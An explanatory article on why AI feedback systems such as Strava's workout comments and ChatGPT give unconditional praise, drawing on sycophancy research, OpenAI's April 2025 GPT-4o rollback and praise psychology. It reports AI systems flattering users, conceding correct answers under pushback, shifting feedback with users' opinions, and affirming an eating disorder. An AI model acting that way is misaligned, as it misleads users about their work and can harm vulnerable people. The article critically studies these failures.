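# Unconditional praise from AI feedback systems: why it becomes empty and how users detect it

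## What unconditional praise is and why AI systems give it

Unconditional praise is praise given regardless of the quality of the work or its result. A grandparent who calls every drawing wonderful is praising unconditionally. Contingent praise depends on the work or result meeting some standard, as when a piano teacher says "good" only after a scale without wrong notes. Both are kinds of feedback, which means any comment to a person on something that person did. Feedback also includes criticism, such as a driving instructor telling a learner that she braked too late.

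The distinction matters for AI feedback systems, which use a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to comment on something the user did, such as a workout, an essay or a plan. Many of these systems praise most of what they receive. The piano pupil can learn from the teacher's "good" because the teacher doesn't say it when the pupil plays badly. That makes the praise informative, meaning that it should change the listener's estimate of how good the work was. Whether praise from software can do the same depends partly on how the software produces it.

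Chatbots do not praise everything. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, gave several models statements of intention and found that replies to some plans, but not others, often opened with phrases like "That's great to hear!" In one illustration, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a user who was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden with "That's great!", but answered the same sentence about Donald Trump with a neutral remark about a significant decision. The praise in that case depended on the topic rather than on how well the user had done anything, so praise can be selective and still give an essay writer no information about the essay.

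### Where praise sits within sycophancy

Researchers mostly study unconditional praise as part of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Calling a person sycophantic implies a self-interested motive. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that an AI system has no such motive, and that its sycophancy results from training data, optimisation targets and design choices that favour agreement.

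Sycophancy covers several behaviours, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured a number of them in five assistants of the time in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked for comments on maths solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again after adding that the user had written, liked or disliked the text. Comments on the same text became warmer when the user had written or liked it and colder when the user disliked it. Sycophancy also includes giving way under pushback and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly conceded a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Those models are out of date, but later researchers still use the same test designs.

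Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give good evidence that praise and agreement are separate behaviors. They recorded a model's internal activations on responses with and without exaggerated praise of the user, and took the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for praise. They found a direction for agreement with false claims in the same way. The two directions were nearly at right angles at every depth of the network. Adding either direction to the activations while the model was writing increased that behavior and barely changed the other. Most of the test material was simple arithmetic and facts, so the result may be less clean in ordinary conversation. Still, a developer who has trained a model to stop endorsing false claims can't assume that it has also stopped giving exaggerated praise.

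### How an automatic workout comment comes about

The best-documented example is Athlete Intelligence, a feature of the exercise-tracking app Strava that writes a short comment on each workout. The outline below draws on an Amazon Web Services case study, *Strava safely transforms the athlete experience using Amazon Bedrock*, and on Strava's statements to journalists.

1. A watch or phone records the session (distance, pace, heart rate, climbing) and the athlete uploads it.
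2. The app adds the athlete's training history. A spokesperson told Cycling Weekly's *Strava says its new AI feature is 'not a novelty'* that this meant the activities of the previous 30 days.
3. It adds whatever the athlete typed as a title and description.
4. This material goes into a prompt, the text that a language model receives as input. Claude Haiku, a model from Anthropic, then writes a few sentences, and a safety filter screens out harmful content.

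Strava's executives say the feature does more than that. When it left its trial phase in early 2025, they told Android Central (*I grilled Strava's execs about the app's future*) that the company was building its own models to analyse the data before it reaches the language model.

The result is typically two or three upbeat sentences. T3's *I've spent four months with Strava's AI-powered Athlete Intelligence feature* (2024) describes a run in 30-degree heat that was slower than the reviewer's monthly average. The AI-generated comment attributed the slower pace to the weather and added "you showed great adaptability".

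Such a system mostly lacks context. T3 found that the feature had no access to the training plan, the athlete's goals or the next race. This is a serious gap because the same numbers can mean opposite things. A pace above the 30-day average is good news in a test run but a mistake on a recovery day. Cycling Weekly's writer rode 4.89 km to and from a concert and received a comment that the ride was faster and longer than average. Pain and illness are even harder to account for. A heart-rate trace may hint at them, but the system has no direct information about either unless the athlete writes it down, and even then the reply may not be sensible. A colleague of the same writer noted that his editor had beaten him in a sprint, and the comment congratulated him on having "crushed" the editor. Fortune (2024) reported that a cyclist who wrote that a car had just hit him got a comment ending "keep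 up the great work".

Other products use more information about the user. According to AWS's *Peloton IQ*, the exercise-equipment company Peloton feeds its models a profile that includes the member's stated goals. Strava removed subscribers' option to turn off the comments when the trial phase ended in February 2025, according to Loupia's *Vous ne voulez pas de l'IA de Strava ?* (2026).

### Why the output leans towards praise

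Missing context explains why a comment can be wrong, but not why the errors are so often flattering. One cause of the flattery is how developers train assistants, before any fitness company gets involved.

Developers usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the people comparing answers slightly prefer warm ones, the reward model gives warm answers higher scores.

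Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens to that liking during training. In the idealised case, each possible answer gets a new probability by the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β stands for how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers contain praise and that the reward model scores each of these one point above the rest. With β = 1 the odds of praise grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the share of answers with praise goes from 50% to 73%. With β = 2 it reaches 88%. So a modest tilt in the scores can become a strong habit. The mathematics applies to any trait that goes with higher reward, praise included, but Shapira and colleagues tested it only on agreement with false beliefs. For each question on which a user had a wrong idea, they generated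 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and ran them through public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the top-scoring answer from a batch then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, which means that preference training can also make a model less sycophantic.

People like being agreed with less than the popular account suggests. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human choices and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers. Most recently, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded answers in three collections of human choices for how far they validated the user (*From Preference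 Data to Personalization*, 2026). In the collection with the largest effect, people preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%. In the collection with the smallest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for validation appeared where it was deserved.

The part of their data most relevant to praise covers users' claims about their own actions and work. Where nobody could verify the claim, two collections still favoured the more validating answer by about eight percentage points, and the third slightly favoured the less validating one. This looks like a real but inconsistent push towards praise, and it depends on who chooses the answers and what instructions they are given.

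Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of pressure toward inappropriate agreement. The first is the grading criteria used in training, where developers increasingly let a language model do the grading. When the criteria stressed values such as supportiveness, a small model showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than when they played those values down. The researchers chose those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so the result demonstrates a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate how common it is. The second source, personal information, had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A workout prompt is structured similarly, with personal history followed by a request for comment, although the experiment didn't include questions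 about runs.

The product's own instructions can also push a model toward praise. The AWS case study on Strava describes an "encouraging brand voice" and quotes a Strava engineer on keeping responses "positive, uplifting, and healthy". In its launch release, Strava promised celebrations for "the wins that drive motivation". A model that has learned to be agreeable and is told to be encouraging will rarely tell anyone that a session went badly. Strava also has little reason to change this, since AWS reports that more than 80% of the users who gave feedback called the comments helpful or very helpful, though people who rate a feature may not be typical.

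The commercial motive is harder to establish. AWS calls personalisation a major driver of "member engagement and retention" in fitness technology, so the interest in return visits is documented. Many users suspect that companies chose praise to secure those visits, which is plausible but remains an inference. Some expert explanations are also guesses. Peterson presumes that RLHF causes the praise but leaves the question open. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn't just hyping you up*, the software executive Alan Bekker could say only that an update to ChatGPT "likely" gave more weight to enthusiasm, though the developer later gave its own explanation.

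### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

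Users found that GPT-4o praised nearly everything. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". Some of the praise could do harm. When a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

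OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days. It said the company had tried to improve the model's default personality but had relied too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was much more specific. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also reported that memory made sycophancy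 worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta experiment with user profiles has since made a broader effect more plausible.

The tests missed the problem because none of the checks before release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, which is roughly what one would expect with a flattering model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their concerns against the favourable numbers and launched anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user metrics look good.

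### Four views of the habit

OpenAI treated the April update as a fault, while Strava presents an encouraging voice as part of the product. Critics of unconditional praise disagree about what is wrong with it, and other people see nothing wrong with it.

1. On the first view, praise that never varies carries no information, and users learn to discount it, giving it less weight because the system would have produced it anyway.
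2. On the second, the trouble is tone mismatch, a gap between the mood of a message and the situation of the person who receives it, as when a cheerful comment follows an injury, a tired session or a poor result.
3. On the third, flattery pleases people even when they know that it is flattery, so seeing through it offers little protection.
4. On the fourth, encouragement is a form of support, and it is a mistake to read it as a verdict on performance.

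## First view: praise that never varies carries no information

A compliment gives a runner information about her run only if a worse run would probably have received a different comment. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this.

### How much one compliment tells the athlete

Suppose that half of an athlete's sessions are good and she can't tell whether the latest one was. Her coach praises 90% of the good sessions and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 sessions, the coach praises 45 good ones and 10 bad ones, so 45 of the 55 praised sessions are good. Praise from this coach therefore raises the chance that a session was good from 50% to about 82%.

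A lavish coach praises 98% of the good sessions and 95% of the bad ones. Out of 100 sessions that makes, on average, 49 good ones and 47.5 bad ones, and praise raises the chance from 50% to only about 51%. Bayes' rule in its odds form shows where the difference comes from:

odds of a good session after praise = odds before praise × (share of good sessions that get praise ÷ share of bad sessions that get praise)

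The ratio in brackets is 4.5 for the selective coach and 1.03 for the lavish one. How often a coach praises doesn't matter by itself. If a coach praised a third of the good sessions and a third of the bad ones, the ratio would be 1, and the athlete would learn nothing from even these rare compliments.

Each of the lavish coach's compliments tells her only a tiny amount, so she would need about 48 independent ones on the same session to learn as much as she would from one of the selective coach's compliments. Asking an app the same question 48 times wouldn't achieve this, because the same model would use the same data and instructions each time.

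Missing praise from the lavish coach is more informative, because it lowers the chance that the session was good to about 29%. But the coach gives no praise after only 3.5% of sessions.

Mutual information, a measure from information theory, averages over both cases. It measures how much a message reduces the listener's uncertainty, on average over all the messages that might arrive. The unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, which is how much the athlete has before she hears from her coach. The selective coach's comment removes about 0.40 bits of that uncertainty, while the lavish coach's removes about 0.005, roughly an eightieth as much.

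The example treats praise as either present or absent, but real comments come in degrees. Imagine a coach who calls 80% of good sessions and 30% of bad ones "superb" and calls all the others "solid". This coach praises every session, but an athlete who knows the habit can put the chance that a session was good at 73% after "superb" and 22% after "solid". The average comment carries about 0.19 bits of information, so inflated praise isn't necessarily empty. Showing that an AI feedback system's praise carries no information requires showing that its comments on good and bad work are hard to tell apart, not just that every comment contains a compliment.

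All of this assumes that the athlete knows what kind of coach she has, which in practice she has to work out.

### Adults and children prefer the selective praiser

People respond to praise roughly in line with this arithmetic, and they start young. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) showed 86 adults two short videos in which a boy called Johnny asked a teacher which of his six tracings of shapes were good. Three followed the lines fairly well and three plainly didn't. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about each tracing and put a star sticker on it. The other did the same for the three good tracings, but said "Hm, this one's okay!" about the bad ones and gave them no sticker. Both teachers kept a positive tone, and the researchers varied which teacher played which part.

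The adults then heard about another child, Kristen, whose two tracings were hidden in envelopes. The selective teacher had looked at one and called it great, and the overpraising teacher had done the same with the other. The researchers asked which tracing Kristen should take to a contest, and 87.2% of the adults chose the one the selective teacher had praised. The adults couldn't see the tracings and both teachers had used the same words, so only the teachers' past behaviour could have made the difference. When asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93.0% named the overpraising one.

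In the second experiment, 40 children aged four and five each traced two shapes and then watched the videos. They heard that one teacher had called one of their tracings great and that the other teacher had said the same about the other tracing. When asked to pick their best tracing to show their own teacher, 72.5% chose the one the selective teacher had praised. Only 55% identified which teacher was trying to be nice, which is about chance, although the researchers think the earlier question may have influenced those answers.

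The children may have preferred the selective teacher simply because that teacher's praise was rarer, with three stars given out against the overpraising teacher's six. To test this, Asaba and colleagues ran a third experiment with 23 four-year-olds, replacing the overpraising teacher with one who praised the three bad tracings and was lukewarm about the three good ones. Both teachers now praised equally often, and 73.9% of the children still trusted the one whose praise matched the quality of the work. That rules out a mere preference for rare praise. The third experiment adds little about empty praise, because praise reliably given to bad work is still informative to anyone who realizes it signals bad work. The evidence on empty praise comes from the first two experiments.

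That evidence is good for what it covers, but the setting was unusually clear. Participants compared two teachers commenting on work whose quality anyone could judge. A runner with one app has no second coach to compare it with and may be unsure how the run went. The participants also had to choose between two envelopes, so the results show which teacher's praise they trusted more, but not how little they valued the overpraising teacher's. They had a practical reason to want an accurate verdict, but Asaba and colleagues point out that learners sometimes want affirmation instead.

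### How praise comes to reflect on the speaker

The adults who said that the overpraising teacher was trying to be nice attributed the praise to the teacher rather than the tracings. Attribution theory is the study of how people assign causes to behaviour. The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people decide whether a reaction is due to the person or to the thing by considering whether the person reacts the same way to other things, whether other people react the same way to this thing, and whether the person's reaction to it is stable over time.

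In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested the proposal by giving 87 Yale students a questionnaire about 16 everyday events, such as "John laughs at the comedian". Students who learned nothing more attributed the events to something about the person in 24% of cases. Other students also read that John laughs at almost every comedian, that hardly anyone else laughs at this one, and that John has almost always laughed at him in the past. With information of this kind, the share rose to 86%. Of the three kinds of information, whether the person reacted the same way to everything had the largest effect, accounting for about 22% of the variation in these answers.

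A coach who praises almost every run is like John, and the runner has good reason to attribute the praise to the coach's habits. When students answering the questionnaire read that John laughs at almost every comedian but that almost everyone else laughs at this one too, only 45% of their answers attributed his laughter to John alone. This suggests that a training partner's praise for the same run could change the runner's mind, though her evidence that the run was good would then come from the partner's praise.

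McArthur acknowledged that the students were given the relevant facts, so the results don't show that people look for such facts unprompted, and that the events concerned other people's behaviour. Applying the results to praise of one's own run therefore goes beyond what the study tested. Kelley later called the general principle discounting. When several causes could each have produced an event, people become less sure of any one of them. If a good run and a coach's cheerful habits would both produce "great work", the phrase is weak evidence of a good run.

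Attribution theory doesn't explain how a listener should divide the credit between the work and the speaker. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, offer a mathematical model that does. In their example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann privately rates it from zero to three hearts. She then weighs up each possible reply roughly like this:

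value of a reply = φ × (how well it informs Bob) + (1 − φ) × (how good it makes Bob feel) − (effort of saying it)

φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight Ann gives to informing Bob rather than being kind to him. The informing part is the logarithm of the probability Bob would assign to Ann's true rating after hearing the reply. The kindness part is the average number of hearts the reply would lead him to expect. The higher a reply's value, the more likely Ann is to choose it.

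The kindness part doesn't depend on how good the poem was, because "amazing" makes Bob feel equally good whether the poem deserved three hearts or none. As φ approaches 0, Ann therefore ends up calling every poem amazing.

Bob doesn't know φ, so he has to infer two things from one remark:

P(rating, φ | remark) ∝ P(remark | rating, φ) × P(rating) × P(φ)

If Ann says "amazing", he can't tell whether the poem was superb or she was being kind. "Terrible" is much easier to interpret, because a speaker who cared mainly about kindness probably wouldn't have said it.

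A simplified example with the earlier numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the athlete thinks her coach is equally likely to be the selective one or a kind one who praises everything. Praise now raises the chance of a good session from 50% to only 61%, compared with 82% if she were sure she had the selective coach. It also raises the chance that she has the kind coach from 50% to 65%. Missing praise is as informative as it would be if she had no doubts, because it can only come from the selective coach, and it lowers the chance of a good session to 11%.

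Listeners do reason somewhat like this. In *Talking with tact*, an earlier paper, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016) had 35 people read short scenes in which Bob commented on something Ann had made or performed, such as a cake. Each scene stated whether Bob wanted to be honest, nice or mean, and readers guessed his true rating on a five-heart scale. When Bob wanted to be nice, readers took his positive words to mean a lower rating than the same words from an honest Bob. They read negative words such as "bad" the same way in both cases. The model predicted that the gap would be wider for stronger compliments, so readers would discount "amazing" from a nice Bob more than "okay". It accounted for about 97% of the variation in readers' average guesses about the honest and the nice speaker. However, the scenes told readers Bob's motive, which makes the task easier than it would be in ordinary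 life.

For the 2020 paper, the researchers studied the speaker's side by asking 202 people what Ann would say, given her true opinion and an instruction to be informative, kind or both. When Ann had to be both about a bad performance, people tended to choose replies such as "It wasn't terrible". To explain this, Yoon and colleagues needed a third goal, the wish to come across as someone who cares about honesty and kindness. The model with all three goals explained the choices at least 50,000 times better than the next best version. This suggests that polite people still convey some bad news through lukewarm wording, so a friend who never criticises can remain informative to someone who recognises a faint compliment.

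Although a language model has no wish to be kind, a user can ask whether the company designed its comments to inform or to encourage. Public information partly answers this for Strava, whose encouraging tone is deliberate. A user who knows this should treat a compliment from the app more like one from a kind speaker than one from an honest speaker.

### When praise implies low ability

Praise can make people think less of their own ability. Wulf-Uwe Meyer and his colleagues found this in a series of studies from the late 1970s onwards, and psychologists call it the paradoxical effect of praise.

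*The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (Henderlong and Lepper, 2002) describes one of these experiments. Two adults took a test that was supposed to show their ability to two teachers, who were secretly working with the experimenter. Both adults then solved a further task correctly. The teachers warmly praised one of them and told the other only that the answer was right. The praised adults typically concluded that they had done badly on the first test, and felt worse, while those without praise concluded that they had done well. Presumably the praised adults reasoned that a teacher warmly praises a correct answer only when it is a surprise.

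Kaspar and Stelz (2013), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, set out competing explanations. In the best-tested one, people assume that teachers praise effort, and that someone who needs more effort to reach the same result must have less ability. In a rival explanation, teachers praise results that are better than they expected, so praise reveals a low expectation. One study of schoolchildren fits the rival explanation rather well. In *Conceptions of ability and the interpretation of praise, blame, and material rewards*, 79 pupils compared two children who had the same test score but had received different reactions. The pupils often said that the praised child usually did worse. Many made such judgments before they understood that needing more effort for the same result implies less ability.

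The effect is common but not universal. Kaspar and Stelz cite an average of 64% of participants across several studies, with large differences between them, and children under nine don't show it. It also depends on conditions that AI feedback systems meet only in part:

- The person giving the praise must know the recipient's ability. A fitness app with a month of training data might seem to, but a chatbot that sees a single essay does not.
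- The recipient must believe that the praise rests on a comparison with other people. Strava's comments mostly compare athletes with their own recent averages, which should weaken the effect.
- In the classic scenario, two people achieve the same result and only one receives praise.

The last of these is the most artificial. Henderlong and Lepper doubt that two children often perform identically and get different reactions in front of each other, and they suggest that praise might not imply low ability if no one else were present. They also associate the effect with praise for exceptionally easy work, but Kaspar and Stelz report that difficult tasks strengthen it, because effort plays little part in easy ones.

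Meyer's finding does not fit easily with the first view. Praise can reveal a low opinion only if the speaker would have withheld it from someone more able, so such praise does carry information, though it is unwelcome. If everybody gets "great job" for a ten-minute walk, the walker can't infer from the phrase what anyone expected of her. An app's compliment on an easy session may therefore be empty or slightly insulting, depending on whether the user thinks it was meant specifically for her. Closer personalisation could make the insulting reading more likely, though nobody seems to have tested this with an AI feedback system.

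### What AI praise varies with

Some AI feedback comes close to the lavish coach's. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) compared several models' comments on students' work and found praise in all 35 pieces of feedback. If praise is always present, its presence can't distinguish one student's work from another's. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found cases in feedback on statistics exams where the model opened with "Good work" although the student's answer was not correct.

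But the rest of those comments did vary. In the statistics feedback, students with correct answers received praise and relatively little explanation, while students who had struggled received more explanation and guidance. A student who had noticed this could have ignored the opening compliment and judged the answer by how much advice followed. In the higher-education study, one model's feedback described a student's critical reflection as more thorough than in the first design but still open to improvement, which is useful information about progress. The comments in both studies were informative as a whole, though the compliments in them may be empty. The first view is more convincing for products such as workout summaries, where two or three upbeat sentences leave little room for anything else.

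A more serious problem for the view, at least in its simple form, is that a model's praise can vary a great deal for the same piece of work. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, reran Sharma and colleagues' feedback test, part of the SycophancyEval set, on a recent small model, GPT-5.4-mini. The text stays the same in this test, and only what the user says about it changes. GPT-4o judged whether the feedback was more positive with the user's statement or without it. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

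Naveed and Fain tested the model with its default behavior and with three sets of instructions: to put accuracy before agreement and skip unnecessary praise, to be validating and gentle, and to affirm the user even at the cost of accuracy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the feedback became more positive after the user's statement. If the statement made no difference, the figure should be around 50%.

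| User's statement | Default model | Told to be accurate | Told to be gentle | Told to affirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7 | 65.2 | 91.6 | 90.4 |
| "I wrote" | 79.5 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| "I did not write" | 45.6 | 48.0 | 39.1 | 37.6 |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The default model's praise clearly varies. Its feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons when users said they liked the work, and in 2.2% when they said they disliked it. The text was the same each time, so its quality can't explain the difference.

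Telling the model to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the excess positivity after "I really like", but after "I really dislike" the feedback still became less positive in 93% of comparisons. People in a separate user study also found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions. Telling the model to affirm the user didn't increase the effect of saying "I really like", perhaps because its feedback was already so positive that there was little left to add.

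A user learns little about quality from praise that follows her opinion, because she already knows her opinion. Suppose half of a poet's poems are good, and she likes 70% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. When she likes a poem, the chance that it is good is about 64%. She tells an assistant that she likes it, and the assistant praises whatever its users like. It would have praised any poem she said she liked, good or bad, so the chance should stay at 64%. Formally, once her opinion is known, the mutual information between the praise and the quality is zero.

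This kind of praise can be more misleading than the lavish coach's. If the poet treats the compliment as a second, independent judgment as good as her own, she will raise her estimate to about 75%, counting her own opinion twice. The assistant may also look selective to her, since it is warmer about the poems she thinks are strong than about those she thinks are weak. Its praise would seem to her to match the quality of the work, much as the selective teacher's praise did to the children in Asaba's experiments.

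Something similar happens between people. Henderlong and Lepper cite the educational researcher Jere Brophy, who found that teachers' praise is often not linked to performance and that pupils often prompt it themselves. Such praise was unrelated to pupils' achievement. A user who writes "I really like this poem, what do you think?" is prompting praise in a similar way.

The benchmark holds the text fixed and changes the user's statement, so it measures the effect of the user's opinion but not how strongly the same model responds to the quality of the work. The percentages show how often the feedback became warmer, not by how much. If saying she liked her work made every comment a little warmer, a user who always said so could still learn from the differences between comments. She would lose that information only if the added warmth raised nearly all of them to the top of the scale. The judge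 was also a language model, and human readers might have called more of the pairs a tie.

Users can avoid part of the problem by asking for feedback without saying what they think of the work. It is harder to leave out that the work is theirs, and feedback became more positive in 79.5% of comparisons when users said they had written the text. An athlete's training log is always her own, so if the same bias exists for workouts, which nobody has tested, it would affect every comment.

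## Second view: the fault is an upbeat tone after injury, fatigue or a bad result

In October 2024, Nash Consing, a 25-year-old video editor, was cycling in Brooklyn when a woman getting out of an Uber opened the car door into his path. He hit it hard enough to need an ambulance. On the way to the hospital, he ended his workout on Strava and told his followers that a car had hit him, that he was "heading to the hospital now lol", and that he might have damaged a rib. Strava's Athlete Intelligence feature, released that same day, commented on his ride (Schwartz, 2024, *Fitness app Strava has a new AI coach*, Fortune).

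The comment began "Ouch, hope you're okay after that car accident!" This fits the note well and could only have come from it, so the usual explanation that the system lacked context doesn't apply.

The feedback then read, "Despite the setback, your activity data shows you're a consistent, well-rounded athlete". The word "setback" treats a possible broken rib as an interruption of training. The rest of the sentence may well have been true, but Consing's news was about the past hour. His ride had ended in an ambulance and offered little to praise, so the feedback praised his training record instead.

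Taken literally, the last words, "keep up the great work!", encourage an injured man to carry on training. Consing presumably didn't take them literally, but a reader who recognizes them as a stock phrase may suspect that the sympathy at the start was one too. There would have been little to object to without the second and third clauses.

Those clauses most likely come from a fixed format. In the5krunner's *Strava AI*, a sports-technology blogger who received many of these comments found that they repeated the same broad types of phrase in the same layout, whether the workout was trivial or close to a personal record. A model following such a format can respond to a crash in the first sentence and still fill the remaining space as usual. This is a guess based on the output, but it fits the encouraging voice that Strava asks for.

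On the second view, this is the typical failure of unconditional praise. Encouragement is welcome on an ordinary day, and an assistant loses credibility only when its cheerful tone shows that it hasn't taken account of what happened. Someone who holds the first view would reply that "keep up the great work" was empty on every earlier ride too, and the crash only made this obvious. The two views therefore disagree about whether such praise is empty on ordinary days.

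Consing laughed and told Schwartz that the feature was "more amusing, but also kind of pointless". The comment seems to have made him respect Strava somewhat less, but not to have hurt him. His note contained a "lol", so a light reply made some sense.

Strava's chief product officer, Matt Salazar, told Schwartz that the response to the feature had been overwhelmingly positive, and acknowledged an "injection of humor". Some of the humor came from users. One wrote that aliens had abducted and probed him, and the tool's comment attributed his raised heart rate to a substance they had probably injected. Salazar said that Strava had built the tool mainly for newer customers who struggle with all the numbers. He did not give details of how the company would develop it.

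Strava ended the trial phase a few months later and added some new features. TechRadar's *Strava has quietly added four 2025 upgrades you might have missed* attributes the decision to positive feedback. The crash comment is now more than two years old, so although it is good evidence about the first release, it is weak evidence about how the present version would answer the same note.

### After an injury

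Praise after an injury may reward training that should stop. Suppose a runner has a sore knee and an app that, like Strava, compares each session with her previous 30 days. Resting for a week would bring her distance below her average, while running through the pain would keep it up and might earn her praise for consistency, even though it is the worse decision.

The praise in that example is conditional because it depends on meeting a standard, but the standard doesn't suit an injured runner. Tone mismatch and unconditional praise are therefore separate faults, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other.

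Praising every workout equally wouldn't solve the problem either, because the app would still praise training and ignore rest. Strava's feature, for example, comments only on activities that athletes upload, so a rest day gets no praise.

How much harm this does is unclear. In the best-documented case, Consing's, an accident had already ended the ride, so he needed no persuading to stop. A runner with a slowly worsening tendon may be looking for permission to continue and could plausibly take a cheerful comment as that permission, but the comment on Consing's crash is not evidence that this happens.

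In *Fitbit's personal health coach in public preview is here*, Google suggests that users of its Fitbit coach, which runs on the company's Gemini language model, type "My knee is bugging me, can you adjust my plan?" If the feature works as described, the user's report changes what the coach recommends next, whereas Consing's report changed only the opening of a comment. Under the second view, users can therefore test whether a system has taken something in by checking whether the rest of its output changes as a result. Google's description is a promise about the product, though, and doesn't measure how often the coach responds correctly to a report of knee pain.

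### Fatigue and illness

Many watches and fitness bands give a recovery score, which estimates how ready the wearer is for hard exercise, usually from sleep, heart rate and recent training. Praise for a hard session on a day when the score is low would contradict the device's advice.

Such a contradiction can easily arise because of how the data are divided. As the5krunner points out, Strava's feature has only limited information about how the body is coping. The blogger contrasts it with fitness-band maker WHOOP's coach, which can also use details that users record themselves, such as alcohol or a late meal. An athlete whose watch recorded a bad night's sleep can therefore upload a run to Strava and receive a comment that doesn't reflect it.

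Feedback based on heart rate could end up praising people for being ill. Cycling Weekly's writer received a comment that called a ride a "standout performance", partly because its "relative effort" was above his average. Strava calculates Relative Effort, its measure of how hard a session was, largely from heart rate. Fever usually raises a runner's heart rate at any given pace, so illness can raise the score. A comment that treats high effort as an achievement would then be praising a symptom. This follows from how the measure works, but no one in these reviews reported it happening.

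In the best-documented case of illness in this literature, the coach responded well. Android Faithful's *Fitbit's Gemini-powered Health Coach is Nicer to Me Than I Am* describes a writer with a weakened immune system who had planned to begin training with Google's coach but woke up with a sore throat. The writer listed the symptoms in the chat, and the coach replied that it was sorry and that the writer's body needed "to prioritize recovery right now". The watch was recording an erratic heart rate and restless sleep, which supported that advice. For the rest of the week, the coach brought up exercise on only one day, after the writer had slept nine hours and mentioned feeling up to some gentle movement.

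The second view predicts that users will like a response such as this one, and the writer did, feeling relieved that permission to rest came from something other than themselves. But we can't tell from this case whether the coach was using the evidence or simply agreeing, because the writer had asked it during set-up to be understanding, wanted to rest, and called the sensor readings "just the confirmation bias I needed". A better test would be a user who reports exhaustion while the watch shows good sleep and a normal heart rate. A coach that recommends rest to everybody who asks for it is more sympathetic than one that is always upbeat, but its approval is just as unconditional. The writer also worried about learning to rely on a chatbot for validation.

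Other users of the same coach have had the opposite problem. TechRadar's *Fitbit's Gemini AI coach is giving users 'unhinged' fitness advice* quotes one who complained of being told to rest every day. TechRadar's Matt Evans found that the coach kept bringing up a minor cold. When he then left the device off for a day, so that it recorded no steps, the coach did not congratulate him but described the day as one of "full recovery". A system that responds to an illness also has to detect when the illness is over.

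These complaints are about bad advice and shouldn't count as complaints about praise. The same goes for most of what users dislike about Google's coach. One user was annoyed that it suggested leaving the dog at home to speed up their walks. *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) lists walls of text, obvious or outdated remarks and advice that contradicts itself. Google released an update in October 2026 that addressed the coach's memory and communication, among other things, but Stinson found some users still unhappy at the end of November.

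### After a disappointing result

The Strava comment that described Cycling Weekly journalist Tom Davidson's lost sprint as a victory also credited him with a "personal best average speed", when he had ridden about 2 km/h slower than usual. The sprint error may have been a misreading, since he had written that his editor "rolled" him, and a model could easily misunderstand the slang. The speed error is harder to excuse, because speed is the kind of data the feature is supposed to summarise.

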